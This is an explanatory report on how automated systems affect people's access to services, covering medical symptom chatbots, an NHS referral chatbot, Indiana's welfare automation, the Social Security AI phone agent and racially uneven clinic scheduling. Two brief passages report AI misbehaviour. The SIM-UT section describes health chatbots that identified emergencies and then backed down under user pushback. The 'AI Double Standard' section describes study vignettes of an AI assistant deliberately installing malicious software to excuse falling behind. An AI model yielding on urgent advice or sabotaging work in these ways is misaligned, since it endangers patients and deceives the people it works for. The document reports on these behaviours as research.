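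Reports written for the supposed chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency than those written for the supposed doctor. They were about a tenth shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6. The effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time, which matters because most of the reports were simulated, and healthy people describing invented symptoms may not care much what the reader learns.

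A tenth of a report's length is a modest loss, and length is only a rough measure of content. The missing 27 characters could be harmless politeness or the words "worst headache ever", which could point to a bleed in the brain. The experiment measured the quality of the reports, not any harm that followed. Participants in both groups also wrote only one report each, so they could not fill the gaps by answering questions.

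Kunde suggests that many people expect an AI to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular about their case, which psychologists call uniqueness neglect. Doubts about the AI's ability and worries about privacy may also contribute. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers present them only as likely.

*Electronic Symptom Reporting Between Patient and Provider*, a 2012 review, however, reports that people generally disclose more symptoms, and more serious ones, through a computer than in person or by phone. Both findings can be true because the older research compared typing to a computer with speaking to a person, while everybody in the Würzburg experiment typed and only the supposed reader changed. A clinic that replaces a phone call with a chatbot changes both how patients communicate and who they think is reading. Patients might be more candid because they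 are typing, but give less detail because they think a machine is reading. These studies don't show which effect would be larger.

The researchers recommend that chatbots show examples of a good description and ask for missing details. Chatbots do not yet do this reliably. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on cases that reveal a patient's information in stages. In some cases, the model should have asked for more information before recommending anything. Even when told to be brief, safe and focused on action, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, and often recommended care before they had the facts they needed. Doctors seem more likely to begin with questions. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, the physicians' first reply to a patient was often a series of questions, while the chatbots usually listed possible explanations and sometimes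 added a question.

Hua and colleagues' result has its own weaknesses. An AI model drafted the cases and scored the answers, and the human reviewers were a public health doctoral student and a medical trainee.

### Why people did worse than the chatbot alone

An Oxford study tested what happens when ordinary people use a chatbot to make a medical decision. Tuoi Tre News reports that Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 people in Britain, gave them descriptions of common medical situations and asked what the problem might be and where to seek help. They randomly assigned people to use either one of three chatbots, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine or the NHS website.

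When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. These users did worse than the control group, according to the researchers' own account, Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*. They were also no better than the control group at choosing where to seek care.

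Some people gave the chatbot an incomplete description, or it misread what they wrote. In other conversations the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, but the person did not notice it or left it out of the final answer. The models avoided both problems when they worked alone because they received the whole scenario at once and nobody had to interpret their replies.

Hua and colleagues give an example of a reply that is hard to interpret. They told ChatGPT-5.5 "I feel dizzy" and asked what to do. The reply advised sitting down and sipping water, then listed a dozen warning signs that would justify an emergency call, followed by common causes. The questions it needed answered came last. Everything in the reply was reasonable, but a dizzy person might well have stopped reading before reaching the questions.

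The models' errors also explain part of the result. On their own, they chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases, so a person who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still often have taken the wrong one. The models in the Oxford study are also old, and newer ones would probably do better alone. It is less certain that they would do better with people, because people still leave out details and newer models still often fail to ask for them.

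Unlike the vignette tests, the Oxford design compares the chatbot with what people would otherwise have used, which is necessary for measuring excess dropout. But StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) notes that the participants were only pretending to be patients. They had no pain to describe, no fear of the answer, and no risk to their own health if they stopped paying attention. The study could therefore show that people misunderstand chatbots, but not how many sick people would quit the chat.

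### A chatbot that brought people in

NHS Talking Therapies treats depression and anxiety in England, and patients can refer themselves without seeing a GP. Some of its services use Limbic Access, a chatbot on their websites that collects a person's details for a referral and then offers standard questionnaires about symptoms. A clinician reads the answers before the first assessment. The chatbot gives little advice that could be wrong, so its effect depends almost entirely on whether people use it and what they tell it.

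In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, Johanna Habicht and colleagues summarise their study of 129,400 patients at 28 of these services. According to The Mental Elf, the researchers matched 14 services that used the chatbot with 14 that used online forms. Total referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others over the same period. The difference is about 90 extra referrals for every 1,000 a service used to receive.

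The increase was larger for some groups. The Loh Down on Science's *Bot Therapy* reports 179% for nonbinary people and 29% for people from ethnic minorities. The first figure probably reflects a small starting number, since going from 10 nonbinary patients to 28 is a 180% increase. The figure for ethnic minorities is harder to dismiss. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* studied the same programme in South London under its former name. It found that Black African and Asian patients had about a third lower odds than White British patients of referring themselves rather than coming through a GP. If all of the chatbot's new patients had switched from the GP route, total referrals would have risen no faster than at the other services, so at least some seem to be people the older routes did not reach.

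The reasons are nearly the opposite of those behind the Würzburg result. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19* reports that people from gender minorities valued the chatbot because they could ask for help without involving a human or fearing judgement. In that study's own interviews, bisexual and gender minority patients gave similar reasons for preferring self-referral. Some people may therefore tell a machine less because it cannot see them as individuals, while others may be more willing to seek help because no person is there to judge them.

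The evidence is good, but the researchers did not assign services to the chatbot at random, so the services that adopted it may have been better run or more eager to grow. Several of the researchers, including Habicht, worked for Limbic, which sells the chatbot.

More referrals also do not guarantee more treatment. In 2021–22, 31% of referrals to Talking Therapies left the waiting list before treatment began (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*). If the 90 extra patients left at the same rate, about 62 would start treatment. This would still be a gain, unless the extra demand lengthened the wait for everyone else.

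Rollwage and colleagues have some evidence against that worry. They compared 21,568 patients who used the same chatbot with 43,294 who came by phone, web form, GP or other routes, at nine services run by one provider. The chatbot's patients had shorter waits, dropped out less and recovered more often. But people who refer themselves through a website may be more motivated than people whose GP suggested therapy, and motivated patients drop out less however they are referred. The researchers adjusted for severity but had no data on the age, gender or ethnicity of patients who came by other routes. This study also comes from the company, so it is not an independent replication.

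The study by Rollwage and colleagues offers some reassurance that patients will tell a chatbot about their symptoms. Once patients had entered the minimum needed for a referral, the chatbot asked whether they would like to say more about their symptoms, and 97% did. Rollwage and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to this extra information, because it helped clinicians prepare for the assessment.

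That 97% leaves out everyone who gave up before reaching the question. The study counted dropout only after a referral existed, as patients who cancelled an appointment and did not book another. Someone who closed the chat after answering two questions does not appear in the data as a patient. The records don't show whether such people were older, more depressed or less fluent in English, or whether they phoned instead. The total number of referrals gets around part of this problem, because it would have fallen if the chatbot had driven away more people than it attracted.

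Patients who disliked the chatbot could still use the phone line, the web form or their GP. This probably explains much of the difference between Limbic Access and Emma, the AI receptionist that some patients in South Yorkshire could not get past. The results for Limbic Access are therefore good evidence for adding a chatbot to a service, but weaker evidence for replacing the phone line with one.

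### What an accuracy test can detect

Tests on written cases are cheap and repeatable, and a company can run them before release. They are the right way to find wrong advice if researchers vary the format and include enough kinds of emergency. Such tests revealed the inconsistent suicide banner, a problem real users might never have reported.

Simulated conversations can find errors that do not show up in single replies. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests of health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India, in which an AI model played users with the language and constraints of the people each chatbot served. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but backed down as the conversation continued. User satisfaction scores would have rewarded this, since people who do not want to go to hospital may be pleased to hear that they don't need to. The developers fixed the problem before releasing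 the revised safety features or expanding the services. A limitation of this method is that simulated users show boredom, embarrassment or fear only if they are designed to.

Researchers need human participants to find out what people leave out or misunderstand, but the participants don't have to be ill. The Würzburg and Oxford experiments both used volunteers, and a company could run similar ones before launch. Researchers have to follow real patients to learn who leaves and who ignores good advice. The physician Sumant Ranji argues in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the real test for patient-facing AI is how it performs in actual triage, where he thinks human clinicians still do better.

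The figures below are invented and follow 1,000 people who have an emergency and open a chatbot.

| What happens | People | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| They leave before getting advice and seek no other help | 100 | Records of unfinished chats, linked to later care |
| They leave out a symptom, and the chatbot tells them to wait | 100 | Experiments with volunteers |
| They describe everything, and the chatbot still tells them to wait | 40 | Written cases |
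| They get the right advice but stay at home | 60 | Follow-up of real patients |
| They go to the emergency department | 700 | Hospital records |

An accuracy test would cover only the 800 people who gave a full description and received advice. The measured under-triage rate would be 5%, or 40 people, although 300 people went without care. Eliminating the model's errors on written cases would help at most those 40.

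The chatbot does not harm all of the 300, because some people with an emergency stay at home whatever they consult. As with the invented booking assistant, the harm depends on how many would have got care without the chatbot, but the 5% under-triage rate does not. That number is hard to find out for ChatGPT because the information is split between OpenAI, which has the conversations, and the hospitals, which have the patients. The Talking Therapies services could compare referrals with and without their chatbot because they were already counting referrals before they introduced it.

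## What happens when an automated system takes the form, answers the phone or books the appointment?

The effect depends on what the organisation builds around the automated step. When Indiana replaced local welfare caseworkers with online forms and call centres, food assistance enrolment fell 15% within a year relative to counties that kept their caseworkers. The US Social Security phone line now serves a larger share of calls than before it expanded automation, but the agency does not survey callers who dealt only with the automated system. At one American clinic, scheduling software that predicts missed appointments made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others, and researchers found a fix that cost very little.

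### Indiana's welfare forms

In 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels set out to modernise Indiana's welfare services, which he blamed for errors, fraud and waste. That December the state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion. People would apply for and renew benefits online or through a call centre, without meeting a local caseworker. About 1,500 of the 2,200 employees of the state's welfare agency moved to IBM's call centres. IBM processed the paperwork for each claim, and the state made the final decision. Some work of this kind, such as returning incomplete forms, could count as a minor task under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

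Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, studied how Indiana's automated system affected food assistance, cash aid for poor families with children, and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The system reached 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May. By then it covered 59 of Indiana's 92 counties and 48% of the state's caseload. Indiana stopped the expansion in January 2009 because the system was performing badly. The state ended the contract that December and moved eligibility work back to local offices.

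Wu and Meyer use court records and earlier research to explain how people lost their benefits. The new call centres were overwhelmed, and tens of thousands of calls went unanswered. Applicants made more mistakes because every call reached a different operator, whereas one caseworker had previously guided each family through the whole application. IBM wanted all records in electronic form, so people had to resubmit documents that the state already held on paper. A single missing document could lead to a denial, even if the applicant had sent it and nobody had processed it. By early 2009 nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing.

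Staff often treated a mistake on a form as a refusal to cooperate, and the notice that followed did not say what the mistake was. One woman missed her renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, and the state cut off her benefits even though she rang the call centre to explain. A deaf applicant could not do the telephone interview that IBM required, which delayed her benefits considerably. Some call centre workers had fallen so far behind that they recommended denials just to make their work look more timely.

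### Measuring the loss

Wu and Meyer measured how enrolment changed in the automated counties and subtracted the change in the other counties over the same months. This method works only if enrolment in both groups would have changed in the same way without automation. The automated counties were smaller, poorer and more rural than the rest, but food assistance enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years before the rollout, which makes the assumption reasonable. The researchers left out Marion and Lake, the two most populous counties, because no automated county resembled them.

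Subtracting the change elsewhere matters because the rollout overlapped with the Great Recession, which was pushing people onto food assistance across the state. In the first 12 counties, the share of residents receiving it fell by 10% within six months, but in the counties that joined in 2008 it fell by 3% or less. An official who compared those later counties only with their own past would have seen almost nothing wrong, although many people who would normally have enrolled in a recession had not done so.

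The table gives the difference in enrolment between automated counties and the others.

| Programme | How often recipients must renew | Fall after one year | Gap six years after rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash aid | Every 6 months, and they must report every change in income | 24% | None |
| Food assistance | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% | 3%, which could be chance |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% | 2% |

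These falls are close to a measure of excess dropout, since they compare the automated service with the one it replaced. But they also include people whom the state refused, rightly or wrongly. Indiana is therefore only partly a case of harm without a wrong decision, because many families lost their benefits through formal denials, which a regulator examining decisions could have found.

The large differences between programmes could arise because people on cash aid cope less well with paperwork, or because the cash programme requires more of it. To separate these explanations, Wu and Meyer looked only at people who were receiving all three benefits just before the rollout. Over the next three years, this group's enrolment fell by 11.5% in cash aid and 4.2% in food assistance, and barely changed in Medicaid. Since these were the same people, the differences must come mostly from the programmes'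 procedures, particularly how often people must prove their eligibility again.

Other checks support the main result. Comparisons with counties just across the state border give similar estimates for food assistance. Comparing all of Indiana with a weighted mix of other states shows a gap of about 10% at its widest, which is plausible since the system covered about half the caseload. Social Security and Medicare, which IBM did not handle, showed almost no change.

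The exception was Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled. IBM did not handle that programme either, but enrolment in it fell by 2% to 3% in the automated counties. Wu and Meyer suggest that caseworkers used to tell people about other programmes, and that people lost this advice when they stopped meeting them. An assessment of IBM's own tasks would have missed the drop because another agency ran the programme.

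### Who left

The people who left food assistance at renewal were worse off than the people who stayed away at the start. New recipients in automated counties had past incomes 8.9% lower than new recipients elsewhere and were 6.7% more likely to have a disabled person in the household, so the new system had mainly deterred better-off applicants. But people who left the programme in automated counties also had incomes 7.9% lower and disability rates 5.1% higher than leavers elsewhere, so those who lost assistance they already had were often the people who needed it most. The pattern is similar for cash aid and Medicaid, though the estimates are less certain.

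Nichols and Zeckhauser's ordeal theory holds that hassle deters the people who need help least. Deshpande and Li, however, found that office closures had the largest effect on people with moderately severe conditions and little education. Wu and Meyer argue that a burden can screen out both the least needy and the neediest. The least needy are mostly first-time applicants, while the neediest are more likely to be long-term recipients facing another renewal. The share of leavers who needed the service, the third term in the formula for people harmed, can therefore differ between application and renewal.

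An average across everyone would have hidden this. The people still receiving food assistance in automated counties had 2.8% lower incomes than recipients elsewhere, so an official might have concluded that the new system was targeting aid well. That would have been partly right, since Indiana's overpayment rate fell sharply after 2008 compared with the national rate, and some of the people who stayed away were probably ineligible. The 15% fall is therefore an upper limit on the share of people harmed, though many of those who left at renewal clearly needed the help.

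The effects on Medicaid lasted longest. Four years after Indiana ended the contract, enrolment in the automated counties was still 2% lower than elsewhere. The study does not establish why, and when Wu and Meyer allowed for shocks shared by neighbouring counties, the fall in Medicaid enrolment could have been due to chance. The falls in food assistance and cash aid over the first three years held up better under the same test.

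### What Indiana can't tell us about modern AI

IBM's system followed fixed rules, put tasks in a queue and relied on people to answer the phones, so it was not AI in the modern sense. Current software could do some of this work much better, for example by reading a scanned payslip on the day it arrives or by taking calls at night. With it, the backlog of lost documents might never have built up, so the 15%, 24% and 4% figures are not forecasts for a state that automates its forms today.

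The study also can't separate the effects of the technology from those of the other changes Indiana made at the same time. The state took away personal caseworkers, became less tolerant of mistakes, sent out notices with no explanation and brought in a contractor. A state could buy a far better document reader and still refuse people over a missing document, or it could keep its caseworkers and use the software to help them. Wu and Meyer mention a similar failure in Texas, which cancelled a contract to computerise eligibility decisions for children's health insurance after thousands of incorrect terminations in only two counties. They contrast their findings with research on automatic enrolment, which has shown benefits from removing steps.

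### The Social Security phone agent

The SSA's national phone line is a closer test of current technology. Since April 2025, an AI agent has answered the calls. It can respond to 74 common questions and handle simple requests, such as ordering a replacement Medicare card, without an employee. Callers with harder questions can try saying "agent" to reach an employee.

The launch was controversial inside the agency. According to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, officials under President Biden had tested a similar bot and held it back. The chief information officer at the time wanted to clean up the policy data first so the answers would be accurate and consistent. One caller, a former Social Security employee, asked how to prevent overpayments to his son. The bot kept giving him stock answers to other questions until it malfunctioned and put him through to a person.

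*How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes about 25 unscientific test calls by AARP, which represents older Americans. Social Security's phone bot failed some basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. Kristen Dama, a legal aid lawyer in Philadelphia, told AARP that the bot had improved dramatically since its launch, but that some of her clients don't know what to ask and that it has hung up on others after treating their question as answered. Many of her clients have cognitive or mental health problems and need somebody to help them explain what is wrong.

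### How the average speed of answer works

The December 2025 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General found the agency's phone figures accurate and its service improved, but the average speed of answer counts a callback as no wait and leaves out callers who give up. In fiscal year 2025, employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold and returned 23.8 million calls. The people on hold waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*, and callbacks took about 109 minutes. Counting each callback as no wait gives an average of about 17 minutes, close to the 16 minutes the agency reported, but counting the actual wait for callbacks gives about 95 minutes.

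Both averages are correct. Someone waiting for a callback can cook dinner instead of listening to hold music for an hour, and measuring time on hold helps an agency decide how many people to employ. But a claimant with a job or a shared phone may be unable to answer when the call comes, and the system stops after three attempts. If staff do not get to a callback by the end of the day, the agency cancels it and does not add it to the next day's list.

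The agency and its critics have used the same audit to support opposite claims. In *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), the Social Security Administration cited it as proof of its record, and Commissioner Frank Bisignano accused "partisan politicians" of undermining trust in the agency. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked for the audit, told Nextgov that he had "lied about call wait times". The audit does not support that accusation, because the published figures were correct. Her stronger point is that real waits were more than three times as long as the published average suggested. Nextgov reports that Bisignano and the agency have used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably. Moore, writing for a seniors' organisation that had doubted the agency's figures, accepted after the audit that the improvement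 was real.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from automation. Between January and June 2025, the average speed of answer fell from 30 minutes to 13, even though the line lost more than 450 employees. Automation and callbacks probably helped, as did the end of a rush of calls about a new benefits law. In July the agency assigned about 1,000 field office employees to the phones, and the average fell further, to 7.5 minutes. The Inspector General credits both the new phone platform and the extra staff.

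### Callers who got no help

Between May and September 2025, 3.8 million callers hung up at the automated stage without giving a response or completing a task. In the same months, the line provided some kind of service to about 25.6 million callers, or roughly seven for every one who hung up. Some of those who hung up may have remembered that the answer was on the website, and some may have rung back.

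The count of people served by automation may also include failures. The agency classes a call as handled by automation if the caller got a response and never reached an employee. A widow who asked about survivor benefits, heard about something else and hung up would appear to count as served, and the survey after each call would miss her too. In summer 2025 the agency said it handled 90% of calls through self-service or by arranging a callback, as Government Executive (2025) reported. A promised callback was therefore enough for a call to count as handled.

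The table compares more recent figures with those from earlier years, using data that the Social Security Administration sent to Senator Susan Collins for October to April of each fiscal year. The last two rows come from subtracting the calls served from the calls received.

| National line, October to April | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 48.2 million | 58.8 million | 48.3 million |
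| Served by an employee | 16.3 million | 17.5 million | 22.9 million |
| Served by automation | 6.7 million | 24.7 million | 13.2 million |
| Served by neither | 25.2 million | 16.6 million | 12.2 million |
| Share served by neither | 52% | 28% | 25% |

The middle column is unreliable. Until April 2025 the agency counted every automated response as a separate call, so a caller who asked two questions could count twice. The auditors' total of 68 million callers served in fiscal year 2025 probably includes some of this double counting, as does the 65% rise it represents. The first column is uncertain too. The Inspector General puts automated calls in 2024 at about 300,000 a month, while the agency's table implies nearly a million.

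Even so, the agency did better in the last column than in the first. It received almost the same number of calls, and half as many ended without service. Service would have improved even if the automated calls had helped nobody, because employees served 47% of calls in 2025–26, up from 34% two years earlier. Measured in calls, excess dropout on the national line is negative.

The remaining 12.2 million calls are a quarter of the total, and the agency has said little about them in its newer announcements. Its average speed of answer for fiscal year 2026 was 5.6 minutes, and it reported no busy signals in the last six months, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). The Social Security Administration (2026) also announced an average of 0.6 minutes for July. Under the method the auditors described, that average could mean that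 almost everyone got through at once, or that 19 callers in 20 took a callback and the other held for 12 minutes. The agency called the July figure a 98% reduction from 34 minutes in fiscal year 2024, but 34 minutes was the average for only the first seven months of that year, and the full-year average was 28 minutes.

### Did the problem move elsewhere?

ABC News reports in *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) that critics say the agency shifted its bottlenecks around. In *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, Romig and O'Connor (2026) estimate that the agency lost about 7,500 employees, or 13%, in the year to January 2026. Employees who answer the national line cannot serve field office visitors on the same day.

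The figures sent to Senator Collins partly support this argument. Field office employees answered 20% fewer calls in October to April 2025–26 than two years earlier. But employees on the national line answered enough extra calls to raise the total for both national and local lines from 31.0 million to 34.7 million. Field offices also had 9% fewer visitors, and the figures don't show whether the people who stayed away had solved their problems online or given up on getting an appointment.

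The local lines, which the Inspector General did not audit, look much worse than the national one. They received 32.1 million calls and served 17.5 million, so 46% ended without service, down from 56% two years earlier. The agency reroutes some local calls, so some callers may appear in both the local and national figures.

Interviews point to people whom the totals might miss. Nextgov's *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* (2026) describes a report based on interviews with 52 lawyers and other specialists who help people claim disability benefits. According to DREDF, the disability rights organisation that co-published the report, one recommendation is that the agency should hire enough staff to meet demand instead of relying on automation. These specialists mostly see people whose claims have run into trouble, so their experience is a poor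 guide to the typical caller, though it may be a better guide to the callers most likely to be harmed. However, the agency reports that the average time to process a first disability claim fell by 40 days, or 17%, between 2024 and 2026, which should help many of the same people.

Kathleen Romig, a former Social Security Administration official and one of the agency's main critics, told The Daily Upside that she hopes service really has improved so much, but finds it hard to believe after such deep staff cuts (*Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?*). The evidence supports a large improvement in how many people get through, but it does not show how many of them got what they needed.

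AARP's account of Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in Alaska, shows what the call figures leave out. She needed to change her bank details and could not reach a person on the local or national line. She asked for a callback that she says never came, and the website locked her out because it did not recognise her middle initial. Her payments stopped, and the nearest office that could help was a flight or a six-hour ferry away. A senator's office eventually solved the problem. If staff had cancelled her callback at the end of the day, the agency would have counted her call as abandoned and left her wait out of every average.

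### Booking the patients who might not come

Appointment software can harm patients even if they all get an appointment. Clinics lose a lot of time to patients who don't turn up. One orthopaedic clinic lost 11.5% of its 25,381 appointments in 2016, according to *Disparities in high risk prenatal care adherence along racial and ethnic lines*. To fill the gaps, clinics overbook, giving two patients the same slot and expecting one to be absent. Newer systems use machine learning to predict how likely each patient is to attend, then search for the schedule that minimizes a combined measure of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime.

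*Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem using an example of five patients and four half-hour slots. The table follows that schedule. The chances of attending are invented, and the waits are calculated from them, assuming every consultation takes exactly 30 minutes.

| Slot | Patient | Chance of attending | Average wait for a patient who attends |
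|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | 90% | 0 minutes |
| 9:30 | D and E | 50% each | 7.5 minutes each |
| 10:00 | C | 50% | 7.5 minutes |
| 10:30 | B | 90% | 3.75 minutes |

D and E share a slot because there is only a one in four chance that both will come. If they do, one of them waits half an hour, and C, who has the next slot, starts late too. B is delayed only if C, D and E all turn up. Putting A and B in the same slot would be much worse for the clinic, since both would come four times out of five.

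This schedule makes sense for the clinic and also benefits patients. The doctor can expect to see 3.3 people instead of 2.8 without E, and E gets an appointment that morning. But patients with a low predicted chance of attending always get the worst slots. In the United States, Black patients miss more appointments on average, partly because of low income and poor transport. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, C, D and E are Black, while A and B are not.

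*Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) found, using data from a large specialty clinic, that state-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. The data covered about 40,000 appointments at the East Coast clinic, according to Jercich, in *Study: Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times for Black patients*. The gap matters more when waits are long, since 30% adds three minutes to a ten-minute wait and eighteen minutes to an hour's wait. Data from one clinic also can't show how large the gap is elsewhere.

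The software predicted missed appointments accurately on average, so it would have scored well on a test of its forecasts. More accurate forecasts would not have removed the gap. A booking system like this one would also fall outside the EU's list of high-risk uses and the American definition of a medical device.

### The price of a fairer schedule

Samorani and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap. The results below come from Shanklin and colleagues' summary. "Cost" means the loss in schedule quality compared with the standard method.

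| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | About 30% | None |
| Treat every patient as equally likely to attend | None | 14% |
| Predict attendance without social and economic data, such as postcode and job status | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | No significant gap | 1% |

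Removing postcodes and job status still leaves a gap in waiting times between racial groups because the software uses a patient's record of missed appointments, which also differs by race. The method in the last row keeps all the predictions and changes only the goal. The standard goal of reducing waiting across all patients lets the software make a few people wait a long time if that saves time for everyone else. The new goal is to reduce waiting for whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest, so the software can no longer make that group wait longer to save time for others.

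The method uses each patient's race, which some clinics may be reluctant to do. Shanklin and colleagues point out that American rules restrict the explicit use of race in lending, housing and hiring, but have not done so in healthcare. They argue that ignoring race helps preserve existing inequalities. A clinic that still objects could use the method in the fourth row, which ignores race but costs the clinic more and removes less of the gap.

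The study measured waiting, so it does not show that anybody left. *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, an earlier summary by Samorani, suggested that a bad experience in the waiting room could make patients less engaged and so more likely to miss appointments. *Predicting pediatric diagnostic imaging patient no-show and extended wait-times*, a study at a Toronto children's hospital, also notes that long waits can discourage patients from coming back. If so, the software would partly cause the absences it predicts, because a patient who waits an hour and skips the next appointment gets a worse record and then a worse slot.

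### Scores that improve when people leave

In all three cases, the organisation was trying to improve a number that could also improve when people gave up. Indiana wanted lower costs, less fraud and easier access, but its call centre workers were under pressure to process claims on time, and a hasty denial closed a claim just as a correct decision did. The state had monthly enrolment figures for every county throughout, so it could have seen the loss of enrolment by comparing the automated counties with the rest.

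Suppose one caller to the Social Security line gets an answer after 10 minutes and another hangs up after 40. The average speed of answer is 10 minutes, because the abandoned call isn't counted. If the second caller had reached somebody after 50 minutes, the average would have been 30, so hanging up makes the service look three times as fast. The agency could correct for this because it already tracks how long people wait before they abandon a call, but it has no comparable record of whether the automated answers were useful.

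The clinic's software added up all patients' waiting time without counting Black patients' waits separately. A patient who gave up and stayed at home added nothing to the total, and the software had already allowed for the absence. Samorani and colleagues could correct the uneven waits with little loss of efficiency because the clinic knew who its patients were and how long each would wait. Their method would not help patients who had already stopped making appointments, since the software can only schedule people who ask for an appointment.

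## Does one bad encounter make people avoid the next service?

Many people say a bad encounter would make them avoid the next service, but few studies have checked what they do afterwards. In experiments, people who read about a government algorithm's failure expected the next algorithm to fail too, and said they would be less likely to apply for benefits than people who read about a human's failure. The best evidence on behaviour comes from a Chinese lender, whose customers paid late slightly more often for a year after an AI had phoned them. Nobody seems to have followed patients or benefit claimants for months after a failed automated contact.

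Lost trust leads to harm only if the person then stops using the service, ignores good advice or doesn't seek care. What people say they will do can differ a lot from what they do. In a survey of 3,566 customers by the consultancy Gartner (2026), only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a negative experience. But *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that undergraduates who ran into ChatGPT's stated limitations were less likely to stop using it, and that some reworded their prompts. This may be partly because people who use ChatGPT more have more chances to reach its limits. People can also keep using a system they don't trust. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, analysed 6,514 Reddit posts about AI in healthcare and found that some writers were resigned to it.

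### From one algorithm to the next

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested whether an algorithm's failure damages confidence in other algorithms more than a person's failure damages confidence in other people. They ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people. In the first, participants read about a woman in Arkansas with cerebral palsy, whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state recalculated it. Half read that an algorithm had done the calculation, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The researchers found a similar gap in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

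The researchers' explanation for the gap is that people think algorithms are all much alike but know that humans vary. The gap disappeared when the researchers told participants that states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have little in common. It also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a person who made the final decision. Knowing more about AI, as measured with a 16-question test, made no difference.

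In three of the experiments, researchers asked people whether they would apply for a public service if they needed it. Higher numbers mean they were less likely to apply.

| Service | After an algorithm's failure | After a person's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Cash aid for families | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Help with consumer complaints | 4.36 | 3.56 |

The midpoint of the scale is 4, so most of these averages are still on the side of applying. The participants were also only imagining a need. Someone who can't pay the rent may apply despite news reports about the algorithm, while someone who is ill and exhausted may be easier to put off than a healthy volunteer. Since everybody read about a failure of one kind or the other, the experiments don't show how many people would have applied otherwise.

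Two later experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) only partly replicated the difference between AI and humans. Both described an office assistant, either an AI or a human, who deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. In the first experiment, with 720 people, the bad impression spread to other chatbot assistants about as much as to other human assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and the questions were about all AIs or all humans, and the bad impression spread only when the assistant was an AI. Because both experiments tested deliberate sabotage, neither shows how people generalise from an ordinary failure such as mishearing a caller.

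### What an AI label does

People also trust advice less when they believe an AI wrote it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people the same answers to medical questions on topics such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. Some believed the answers came from a doctor, others from an AI, and others from a doctor working with an AI. ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a doctor had edited them. People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought an AI was involved, though just as easy to understand. In the second experiment, which used a representative British sample, they also said they were less willing to follow the advice.

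Adding a doctor did not restore trust here, but human oversight removed the gap in Longoni and colleagues' experiment. This may be because participants in that experiment read that the person would make the final decision. Reis and colleagues cite another study in which trust rose when people were assured of this.

The second experiment had one small measure of behaviour, which was whether participants saved a link at the end to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. The share who did so was 19.3% for the doctor, 18.5% for the AI and 22.9% for the two together, and the AI's involvement made no significant difference. But with 410 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about eight percentage points or more. Saving a link is also a sign of curiosity, and a smaller step than taking a medicine or booking a scan.

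Labelling a caller as AI can change people's real decisions. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment by Luo and others in which AI callers were as good as proficient human callers at persuading borrowers to renew a loan. When the AI disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80%.

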